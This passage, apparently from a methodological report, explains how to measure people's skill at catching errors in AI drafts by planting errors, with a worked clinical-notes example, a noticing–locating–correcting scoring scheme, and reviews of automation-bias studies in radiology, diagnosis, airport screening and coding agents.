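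Seven properties with two options each give 128 kinds of error, too many for a test of reasonable length to cover. The tester therefore has to choose the two or three properties that matter most in the job and spread the others evenly across the planted errors. If all the omissions were serious and all the wrong statements trivial, she could not tell which of the two properties had made people miss an error.

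### Errors that are too easy or too hard

A reviewer who catches almost no errors at the start has little room to get worse, which is called a floor effect. Suppose a physician has a 25% chance of catching each of four planted errors. She will catch none of them about 32% of the time, so a score of zero a year later would be weak evidence that her skill had declined.

Errors that are too easy to catch create a ceiling effect, which can also hide a change in skill. If everyone catches an impossible date, reviewers may lose a good deal of skill before anyone starts to miss it. The same test can also be too easy for one person and suitably hard for another. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports. Their individual catch rates ranged from 42% to 92%, which left the best reader little room to show improvement.

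For a study of decline, a sensible target is a set of errors of mixed difficulty, of which people catch roughly 70% at the start. But the tester shouldn't delete every error that the pilot group missed. If nobody catches a serious error that the AI really makes, the office needs to know that now, even if the error isn't useful for measuring change. She can report those errors separately and leave them out of the score that she compares over time.

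### Natural and artificial errors

Software developers have planted errors for decades. In mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, a tool makes one small change to a working program, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and the developer checks whether the program's tests fail. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to detect the change. The method assumes that programmers' real mistakes are mostly small departures from a correct program, and that tests that catch small mistakes will also catch larger ones.

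Those assumptions are about automatic tests of human-written code, so they give little reason to expect that a person who spots a reversed sign will also spot a plausible misunderstanding of the program's purpose.

Researchers who train AI models to criticise code have also used planted errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them. The descriptions served as an answer key. The researchers also tested their critics on ChatGPT's own mistakes, because critics that did well on inserted bugs might not do as well on those.

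*RTLReviewBench* compared the two kinds of error directly, using the same chip designs. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by AI models (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed more of the real bugs. The paper suggests that this is because an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits inside code that a model generated to look right. The reviewers wrongly rejected correct designs at almost the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, since the correct designs were identical.

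Fox and colleagues also ran three AI judges on 261 real notes from commercial products. None of the cut-offs they had used to flag notes with planted errors worked on the real notes. But after they recalibrated a judge that had done well on the planted errors, it still beat the best of the eight simpler designs on the real notes. So planted errors may be a better guide to which of two reviewers is stronger than to how many real errors either will catch.

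Both comparisons used AI reviewers, and people may respond differently. If people also find artificial errors easier to detect than natural ones, a single test will overestimate how well they check real work. A repeated test could still show a decline, because the same overestimate would affect both scores, but only if people's ability to detect both kinds of error declines together. An engineer who no longer understands a program might still notice a reversed comparison but miss a wrong assumption about the data. A test with only artificial errors would not show that decline. Including some natural errors in each version of the test would let the tester check for it.

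### An example with 40 clinical notes

Suppose a clinic wants to test doctors who sign notes that an AI has drafted from recorded consultations. Each test item pairs a transcript with a note. The clinic uses 24 notes without errors and 16 with one error each. It plants only one error per note because a doctor who flags a note with two errors may have found only one of them.

| Planted error | Notes | Reason |
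|---|---|---|
| A missing allergy, medicine or finding | 6 | Audits find that omissions are the most common errors |
| A wrong dose, date or side of the body | 4 | The doctor can catch it by checking one line of the transcript |
| An examination that never happened | 3 | Two of three commercial products that Fox and colleagues' team audited invented examinations in notes of telephone calls |
| A suspicion written up as a diagnosis | 3 | The doctor has to judge the reasoning, because the transcript does mention the condition |

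Eight of the 16 errors are serious and eight are minor, and every row has both kinds. Among the wrong details and overstated diagnoses, some make the patient seem more ill and others make the patient seem less ill. At least six of the errors are copies of mistakes the clinic found in its own AI drafts.

The set excludes omissions where the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. Real notes contain many of these, and Fox and colleagues' judges did little better than chance on them, but doctors could reasonably disagree about whether such a note is faulty. For the same reason, a flag counted as a false alarm must be clearly wrong. Some of the clean notes contain something unusual but correct, such as a high dose that the doctor did prescribe. Without these notes, a reviewer could do well by flagging anything odd.

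Sixteen faulty notes in 40, or 40%, is somewhat more than doctors would see at work. In the audit of commercial products, 31% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. The share of faulty items can affect how people review them.

The clinic needs 32 usable faulty notes to make two matched versions. Fox and colleagues discarded about a third of their attempts at planting omissions (92 of 277), so the clinic should draft about 48. It pilots the notes with ten doctors who won't take part in the main study. At four minutes a note, one version takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is a reason to split it into two sittings and not to make it longer.

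Sixteen errors are still too few to judge one doctor precisely. A doctor with a 70% chance of catching each error would average about 11 hits. If her ability stayed the same, her scores on the two versions would differ by about two hits on average through luck. Across 30 doctors, luck would typically move the average by less than half a hit. Each row of the table has only three to six errors, which is too few to score each doctor on it, but the clinic can compare the rows across the whole group.

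The total score also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of wrong details and 40% of omissions. With 12 wrong details and 4 omissions, her expected hit rate is 78%. With the numbers reversed, it is 53%. The clinic should therefore report a hit rate for each kind of error and keep the mix the same in both versions.

Neither hit rate covers kinds of error that nobody planted. If the AI starts to put one patient's history into another patient's note, the clinic's doctors could score well on this test and still miss every case. *FLAWS* had models write errors that undermined each paper's main claims, to reduce its dependence on a fixed list. That gives more variety, but the errors are still ones a model wrote when asked to make a mistake.

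## Running a planted-error test

Doctors' scores on the clinic's 40 notes will depend on how the clinic runs the session. A doctor told to "find the mistakes" will read more suspiciously than one told to "review these as you normally would". The second instruction is better for testing everyday checking because only it resembles a doctor's daily work.

The doctors also need to know what counts as an error, how to flag one and whether they may look at the transcript, but not how many notes contain errors. Telling them that the AI is occasionally wrong gives them little help. Lyell and colleagues told their students this, and the students still missed most of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were wrong. A stronger warning might change how carefully people check, so every doctor should hear the same script on every test date.

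### From the first note to the debriefing

Some experimenters start with a series of correct outputs so that reviewers come to trust the system. Doctors who have used the tool for a year already have a view of it, so they need this less. The order may not matter much. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports an experiment that varied when physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions and found no effect on whether they accepted later ones.

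An opening run of clean notes also raises the error rate in the rest of the session. If the clinic used ten of its 24 clean notes for the run, 16 of the remaining 30 notes would be faulty, and doctors would notice that this isn't normal work. The clinic could add clean notes, or open with only four or five. The length of the run should vary between versions of the test, or doctors who take it twice may learn that the opening notes have no errors.

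After the opening, a computer should shuffle the notes separately for each doctor. People may speed up as a session goes on, and they check more closely for a while after seeing the AI fail. In a fixed order, one obvious error near the start could raise everyone's hit rate on the errors that follow.

Time limits should match the time people have at work, because time pressure can make answers less accurate without changing the number of misses. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), a wrong AI estimate moved an expert from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Under time pressure, that rate was about the same, but the experts' final answers were further from the truth. The sample was too small for more than a description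 of the averages.

During the session, nobody should tell the doctors which errors they caught, because that would turn the test into training. Afterwards, the clinic should explain that it planted the errors and ask whether anyone had guessed. A doctor who worked it out by the tenth note was no longer reviewing as usual, so the clinic should also calculate the results without her.

The clinic can't hand out the answer key if it wants to use the same notes again. It can still tell each doctor which kinds of error she missed, and it should do so promptly if the errors were serious. This feedback may improve her next score, so the clinic should record what it told her.

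### Wrong advice in a mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran a session much like this one, with wrong suggestions in place of faulty notes. In this experiment, described earlier, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They received suggestions from a simulated AI system, which could also show a heatmap of its supposed evaluation.

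The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. The direction of the error also mattered. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

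The radiologists also read faster as the session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. They may have been getting used to the software or taking less care, and reading times alone can't show which.

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measures how people respond to advice at one moment. The same radiologists produced both columns of the table in a single session, which is too short for them to lose skill at reading mammograms. Measuring skill loss would have required testing them before and after a period of AI use.

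The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the results can't show how many they would have rated correctly alone. Correct suggestions may account for some of the 80%. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating may also have rejected the advice and chosen a different wrong category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, handles this by counting an answer as automation bias only when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion.

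The radiologists' response may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate regardless of its label.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations,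 and about 70% in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The experimenters gave half of the physicians the model's six recommendations unaltered and gave the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of them. Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set.

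Those averages cover all six patients. If the faulty recommendations did not harm the diagnoses of the other three patients, the unadjusted drop in correct top diagnoses for the three affected patients was about 29 points, twice the reported gap.

The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. The trial can't show whether the course protected the physicians, because all of them had taken it. Like the mammography experiment, the trial tested people only once.

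### Why a test with many errors may be too optimistic

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people are less willing to say they see one, so their rates of hits and false alarms both fall. They also look at fewer objects before they give up.

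*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many failed attempts to remove the effect. Experimenters have made people wait before answering, split the display into two parts, and shown searchers which areas they hadn't looked at. Experience doesn't remove it either, since trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

A test with 30% errors may overstate the share of errors people catch when only 1% of the AI's output is faulty. A doctor who finds a mistake in about every third note learns that the AI is unreliable and has good reason to keep looking. At work, she might approve a hundred good notes before the next bad one. But a separate test at the real rate would be impractical for a clinic, because including 16 errors would require 1,600 notes, which would take each doctor about 107 hours at four minutes a note.

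The size of the overstatement is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from people searching for objects or letters on a screen, which is a different task from checking a note against a transcript. A fixed correction is therefore not a reliable way to convert a score at 30% into a score at 1%.

Some trials that use a model's real errors report much lower rates of harm, but they calculate them differently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. Both percentages are shares of all observations, including those where the AI was right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' low scores cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and people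 fail to catch half of those errors, the harm affects only 0.5% of all cases.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports test baggage screeners during live work with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that the image was a test. Many countries require airports to use this system. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) says it gives screeners practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

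Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at one airport, and earlier studies elsewhere found roughly 80% to 90%. Screeners who do better on the projected images also do better on a certification test, which is some evidence that the system measures a real ability. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, relative to airports that did not. US performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well the system works there.

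The main flaw is that some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and they judged 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the projected object seemed to pass through another item, such as the heel of a shoe. In other images, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

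Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. A screener could learn to look for bad projections instead of weapons. The official score is also only a hit rate, so it doesn't measure how often screeners stop harmless bags.

Planted test items can change the ability they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Few of the displays contained a target. They then added displays that all contained a target, which was the same letter in most of them. In the ordinary displays, the hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant.

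If the benefits office planted only wrong deadlines, Marta might get better at finding wrong deadlines but no better at noticing missing evidence. The office could easily mistake her rising score for a general improvement in her checking. To avoid this, it should plant several kinds of error and change the mix often.

Becker and colleagues recommend giving people feedback on planted items, especially the ones they miss. Students who got feedback did better overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but their advantage was not clearly larger in the part of the experiment with the extra displays. The two groups may have differed from the start. Feedback is still useful in a training programme, as long as the organisation doesn't treat the resulting scores as a measure of how well people check without training.

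### Three ways to test the same reviewer

A low hit rate in ordinary review doesn't reveal whether the reviewer lacks the skill or isn't using it. A tester can learn more by giving her matched items under three conditions:

- **Ordinary AI use.** She reviews AI drafts as she would at work, without hearing that this set contains planted errors.
- **AI removed.** She handles similar cases alone.
- **Explicit search.** She reviews AI drafts knowing that some contain errors and that her task is to find them.

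The table gives the likeliest explanation for each pattern when the score in ordinary use is low.

| AI removed | Explicit search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | She has the skill but defers to the AI or checks too little |
| High | Low | She can do the work but struggles to find errors in a finished draft |
| Low | High | She can check a draft when she tries, but can't do the work alone |
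| Low | Low | She lacks the knowledge, though she may never have had it |

Suppose Marta catches 2 of 8 errors in ordinary use and 7 of 8 in the explicit search. She can recognise the errors, so she probably hasn't forgotten the rules. If she catches only 3 of 8 in the explicit search, lost knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. The tester also has to compare her false alarms in the two conditions, because someone who expects errors may simply flag more drafts.

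Studies of medical images have used two of these conditions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Without the marks, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers each rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks, the very experienced readers still did so in 19, but the inexperienced readers did so in only 7. Because the two groups did equally well without the marks, the gap came from deference to the AI. The numbers are small, and very experienced radiologists did follow wrong advice in the mammography experiment.

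An AI's failure to flag a problem can have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

A tester can also compare a reviewer's answers to the same item before and after she sees the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17.

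Those 17 changes are hard to attribute to missing knowledge, though some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible in other ways. Answering first and then examining the sources may also make people more careful than they are at work.

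The explicit search has to come last, because a reviewer can't forget that she was looking for errors. By then she may be tired or better practised. A large study can avoid this by randomly assigning each reviewer to one condition, but then the researchers have to compare different groups instead of the same people.

A study that uses the same items twice needs a gap between readings so that people forget them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) left six weeks. But its radiologists always read without the AI first, which makes any benefit from practice look like a benefit from the AI. Where possible, half of the reviewers should start with the AI and half without it.

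### Suspicion and consent

An office that plants errors in live work can't keep it secret for long. Once Marta knows, she may check more carefully, which would move her score in ordinary use closer to her score in an explicit search. This matters less if the planting is permanent, because expecting a test is then part of her normal work. But if the office stops, her old scores may no longer describe how she checks.

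Staff who suspect a test may also fail to report real errors. Marta, for example, might find a payment to someone who has died, assume that the tester put it there and not report it. The office should require staff to handle every suspected error as real, and the software can notify them immediately afterwards if it was a test, as the airport system does.

Reviewers can consent to a test without knowing its details. The notice "Over the next six months, some drafts will contain errors that we have planted" is honest and gives no dates. A researcher who makes up an AI product for the test should get approval from an ethics committee beforehand and tell participants the truth as soon as the study allows. Because employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, managers should see only group results, unless staff know from the start that their own scores have consequences,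 as at airports.

### Keeping planted errors out of real use

Patients and benefit applicants have not agreed to let anyone put mistakes into their records. Threat image projection avoids this problem by adding a weapon to the X-ray image without changing the bag. An office can avoid it by inventing both the applicant and the file. The file has to be complete, or Marta will recognise the test as soon as she opens it.

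The safeguard should be automatic, so that no one has to remember which drafts are fake. When Marta approves a planted letter, the software should record her decision and delete the letter. The system that sends letters should also reject the invented applicant's number, in case the deletion fails. A software company can keep planted bugs in a separate copy of the code that its release system blocks from publication.

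Clinical notes need more care, because a nurse or another doctor might act on a note before the reviewing doctor signs it. The clinic should never put a planted note into a real patient's record, even briefly. At the end of each day, someone should check that the number of planted items withdrawn matches the number sent out. Anyone who uses reviewers' approvals to train the AI also needs the list of planted items, so that they don't count a planted mistake as acceptable output.

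Planted items also take time away from real ones. At four minutes a note, 15 planted notes a week would take a doctor an hour. The clinic should set aside that time and pause the test when real patients' notes are piling up.

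## Scoring noticing, locating and correcting as separate outcomes

A reviewer can flag a faulty draft, which counts as a hit, without correcting it. Some of the physicians who reviewed AI-written replies edited a faulty one but left the error in, and most of the airline pilots noticed the altimeter problem but still followed the broken instrument. A tester who records only the flags, or only the final letter, can't tell whether a reviewer failed to notice, locate or correct the error.

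Researchers can score three outcomes for each planted error. Noticing means judging that something is wrong with the item. Locating means identifying what is wrong and where. Correcting means repairing the error without adding a new one.

### Scoring rules and hard cases

Marta notices an error if she flags the draft, questions it or refuses to approve it. She locates the error if she points to the faulty passage and her explanation matches the answer key. If the error is an omission, she has to say what the draft lacks. She corrects the error if the version she approves is right on that point and adds no new errors.

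The table applies these rules to a draft that gives the applicant 30 days to appeal when the rule is 14.

| What Marta does | Noticed | Located | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the draft | No | No | No |
| Flags it because she thinks the applicant's name is misspelt, which it isn't | Yes | No | No |
| Underlines "30 days" and says it should be "30 working days" | Yes | Place only | No |
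| Says the deadline should be 14 days and passes the draft to a colleague | Yes | Yes | Not attempted |
| Changes 30 to 14 but deletes the address for appeals | Yes | Yes | No, new error |
| Changes 30 to 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a new letter with the right deadline, without having seen the wrong one | No | No | Error gone by another route |

If Marta flags the letter because of the misspelt name, she is right to flag it, though for the wrong reason. Her flag has some value because the next person to read the letter may notice the wrong deadline, but it is no evidence that she knows the appeal rules. If she often flags drafts for bad reasons, that should show up as false alarms on clean drafts.

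Underlining "30 days" earns her credit only for locating the error, because her diagnosis would give the applicant a deadline that is also wrong and even longer. The tester should record the location and the diagnosis separately so that other researchers can apply a stricter or looser rule later.

The new letter is the hardest case to score. The applicant gets the right deadline, so the office may be satisfied, but a study that counted this as a catch would credit Marta with spotting an error she never saw. The same happens when a programmer asks an AI to rewrite a function and the second version happens to be right. The tester can separate these cases from real catches by having reviewers flag a draft before they edit it, or by asking them afterwards what they changed and why. Either request makes reviewing slightly different from normal work, so the tester should make the same request on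 every test date.

Translation researchers have scored repairs this way for years, because many translators now edit machine translations. Bodart, Piette and Lefer, in *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*, sort what an editor does into seven categories. An error in the machine's text can lead to a missing, incomplete, unsuccessful or successful edit. A change to a passage that was already right can add value, be unnecessary or introduce an error. In 30 texts edited by translation students, they counted 291 successful edits and 196 edits that introduced an error, which a study that counted only repairs would have missed.

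The scoring rule can change the result a great deal. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2022), in *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees*, scored the same edits under seven rules. Eleven trainees edited a machine translation from Dutch into French with 16 errors that the researchers expected them to handle. They also revised a human translation with 13 planted errors. Three of the rules gave these average scores:

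| Scoring rule | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the error, whether or not the repair worked | 48.3% | 66.4% |
| Repaired the error | 25.6% | 62.9% |
| Repaired the error, minus new errors introduced | 19.9% | 46.9% |

Trainees repaired nearly every error they detected in the human translation, but about half of those they detected in the machine translation. Machine translation may not be the cause of this difference, because the two texts contained different errors and the trainees spent 53 minutes on the machine translation and 88 on the human one. The detection score also counts a failed repair as a detected error, although some trainees may have changed the passage for another reason.

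### The chain from noticing to correcting

The three outcomes fit together in one equation:

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(located given noticed) × P(corrected given located)

P stands for probability, and "given" restricts the count to errors that passed the earlier stage. If a reviewer notices 60 of 100 errors, locates 45 of those 60 and corrects 36 of those 45, the equation becomes 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.36.

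Because the success rates at each stage multiply, a loss at one stage lowers the share of errors corrected as much as an equal proportional loss at another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates US food-assistance payments, with an AI noticing errors and a person correcting them. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI's detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, and 17 also reached it if the reviewers' correction rate fell by that much instead.

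The equation covers only corrections made after someone has noticed and located the error. It leaves out the new letter with the right deadline, and errors removed by a second reviewer or a later automatic check. To get the share of errors that never reach an applicant, the tester has to add the shares removed in these other ways to the product. In the food-assistance simulation, ordinary review of the unflagged cases also removed errors. With that review included, 25 jurisdictions reached the target at the lower detection rate and 24 at the lower correction rate. Failed corrections did slightly more harm because a flagged case got no ordinary review afterwards.

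### The coding-agent study

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed people through more stages than this. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote code directly into the file. Six participants rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

Before submitting each task, participants had to get the code to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

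Each participant did two tasks under each of three conditions. In one, the agent's code was correct. In another, it was wrong but passed the checks (a silent defect). In the third, it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task from each condition in each of two rounds, and saw their first-round results before starting the second.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The agent's silent defect was to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

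Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 silent-defect cases. They used the participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each case got:

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All silent-defect cases | 71 | |
| Made some check beyond the required ones | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
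| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants resolved two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71 (39%). According to the paper's text, both participants inspected and edited the code by hand, but a figure caption attributes one of the two fixes to a generic check.

Recognising the defect combines noticing and locating, so the study can't separate those two outcomes. In the equation's terms, participants noticed and located 30 of 71 defects (42%) and corrected 26 of those 30 (87%). Most failures happened during the search that comes before noticing, which the earlier rows describe. Of the 43 unresolved cases, 29 ended without a relevant check. In six of those, the participant relied only on the required checks, and in the other 23 they did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

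In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant. A log of tests would make these participants look diligent. The method may also undercount people who checked by reading the code closely, because silent reading leaves few traces.

### What went with better detection

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They made an extra check in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but recognition of the defect rose from 30.6% to 54.3%. After adjustment for the task, the increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not.

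By then, the participants had practised and seen their first-round results. One said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A gain this large within one session could easily hide a loss of skill in a study that tests people twice.

Results varied even more by task than by round. Nine of 12 participants (75%) resolved the defect involving refunds, but only one of 12 (8%) resolved the defect in a task about merging overlapping class times. In that task, the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Pilot testing had not revealed how much the tasks would differ. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends as much on these six defects as on the people looking for them.

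The rate at which programmers resolved silent defects rose with proficiency, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. This fits the claim that people check work using knowledge they gained from doing such work themselves, but participants rated their own proficiency, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced.

Experience with AI agents had no clear association with success. This is weak evidence against the hope that people learn to check agents by working with them, since experienced users should then have done better. The study also can't show deskilling, because it had only one session.

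A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after code that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. However, the 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 from only six, and the mix of tasks differed between the two orders. Across the whole study, participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive, which seems right. If it is real, it is another reason to shuffle the items in a test.

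### Equal correction rates, different failures

Marta and Joe could correct the same number of drafts yet need different kinds of help. Suppose the benefits office gives each of them 40 faulty drafts, and each notices errors at the same rate as in their first test.

| | Noticed | Located | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 10 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joe | 35 of 40 | 30 of 35 | 9 of 30 |

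Both of them correct 9 of 40 errors (22.5%). Marta repairs almost everything she finds, but she finds little because she skims. A rule that she open the file before approving a draft might help her, but more practice at writing letters would not. Joe finds most of the errors but often repairs them badly. For example, he corrects the payment in one sentence and leaves the old figure in the next. He needs practice at writing letters, or a set of standard paragraphs to paste in.

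The office could also have Joe pass the errors he locates to Marta. If she corrected 90% of them, as she does with those she locates herself, 27 of his 40 drafts would go out correct. A manager who knew only that both caseworkers scored 22.5% would have no reason to try this.

### Later stages have fewer and easier errors

But Marta's 90% may be too high for Joe's errors, because it comes from ten errors that she found herself. Errors that are easy to find may also be easy to fix, so she might do worse on the ones she would have missed.

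A proofreading experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave 24 young and 24 older adults four passages with 24 errors each. Two of the passages marked every error in bold italics, so participants only had to correct them. In the other two, they had to find the errors first.

In the unmarked passages, people missed 39% of the errors and repaired 59%. They therefore repaired about 97% of the errors they found (59 out of 61), which makes repair look easy. In the marked passages, they repaired only 83%, probably because the marked errors included ones they would not have found themselves, and some of these were harder to repair. Marking helped most with errors of meaning, such as "moon" in place of "sun", and less with spelling and grammar.

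This selection can also distort a comparison over time. Suppose that a year ago Marta located 30 of 40 errors and corrected 24 of those, or 80%. She now locates 10 and corrects 9, or 90%. Her correction rate may have risen only because she no longer finds the difficult errors.

The tester can avoid the problem by testing the later stages directly. She gives Marta some drafts as usual, some with a note that the draft contains an error, and some with the faulty passage marked. The drafts with a note test locating and the marked drafts test correcting, including on errors Marta would otherwise have missed. The mark shows where the error is but not what is wrong, so a failed repair may still mean that she didn't understand the error. The three groups of drafts need errors of equal difficulty, which makes the probe set larger.

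The coding-agent study has the same limitation. Its rates of 86% to 88% at the later stages cover only the 40 cases in which a participant made a relevant check. They don't show how the other participants would have done if they had seen the revealing evidence.

### Confidence, time and activity

Reviewers' confidence ratings are a poor substitute for scoring their performance on planted errors, though they are much easier to collect. In the coding-agent study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed or failed to fix the silent defect. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed after participants saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

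Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same with 86 programmers who judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers were right about 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Poor AI-written explanations made them more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99), but not more accurate. Confidence is still worth recording, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong letter won't ask for a second opinion.

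Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants in the coding-agent study resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparisons within the same person, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Participants rated themselves after each task, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

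Time spent on a task is also a flawed measure of how well people check, but for a different reason. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect once they caught it. The pattern also reverses between tasks. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task with class times, where one in 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the task with refunds, where nine in 12 did.

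Activity logs can be misleading because they don't show whether someone who has stopped typing is thinking about the task or has stopped paying attention. When participants resolved a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they didn't. Typing speed and cursor movement made no difference. Participants may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, but in interviews before the experiment, one AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

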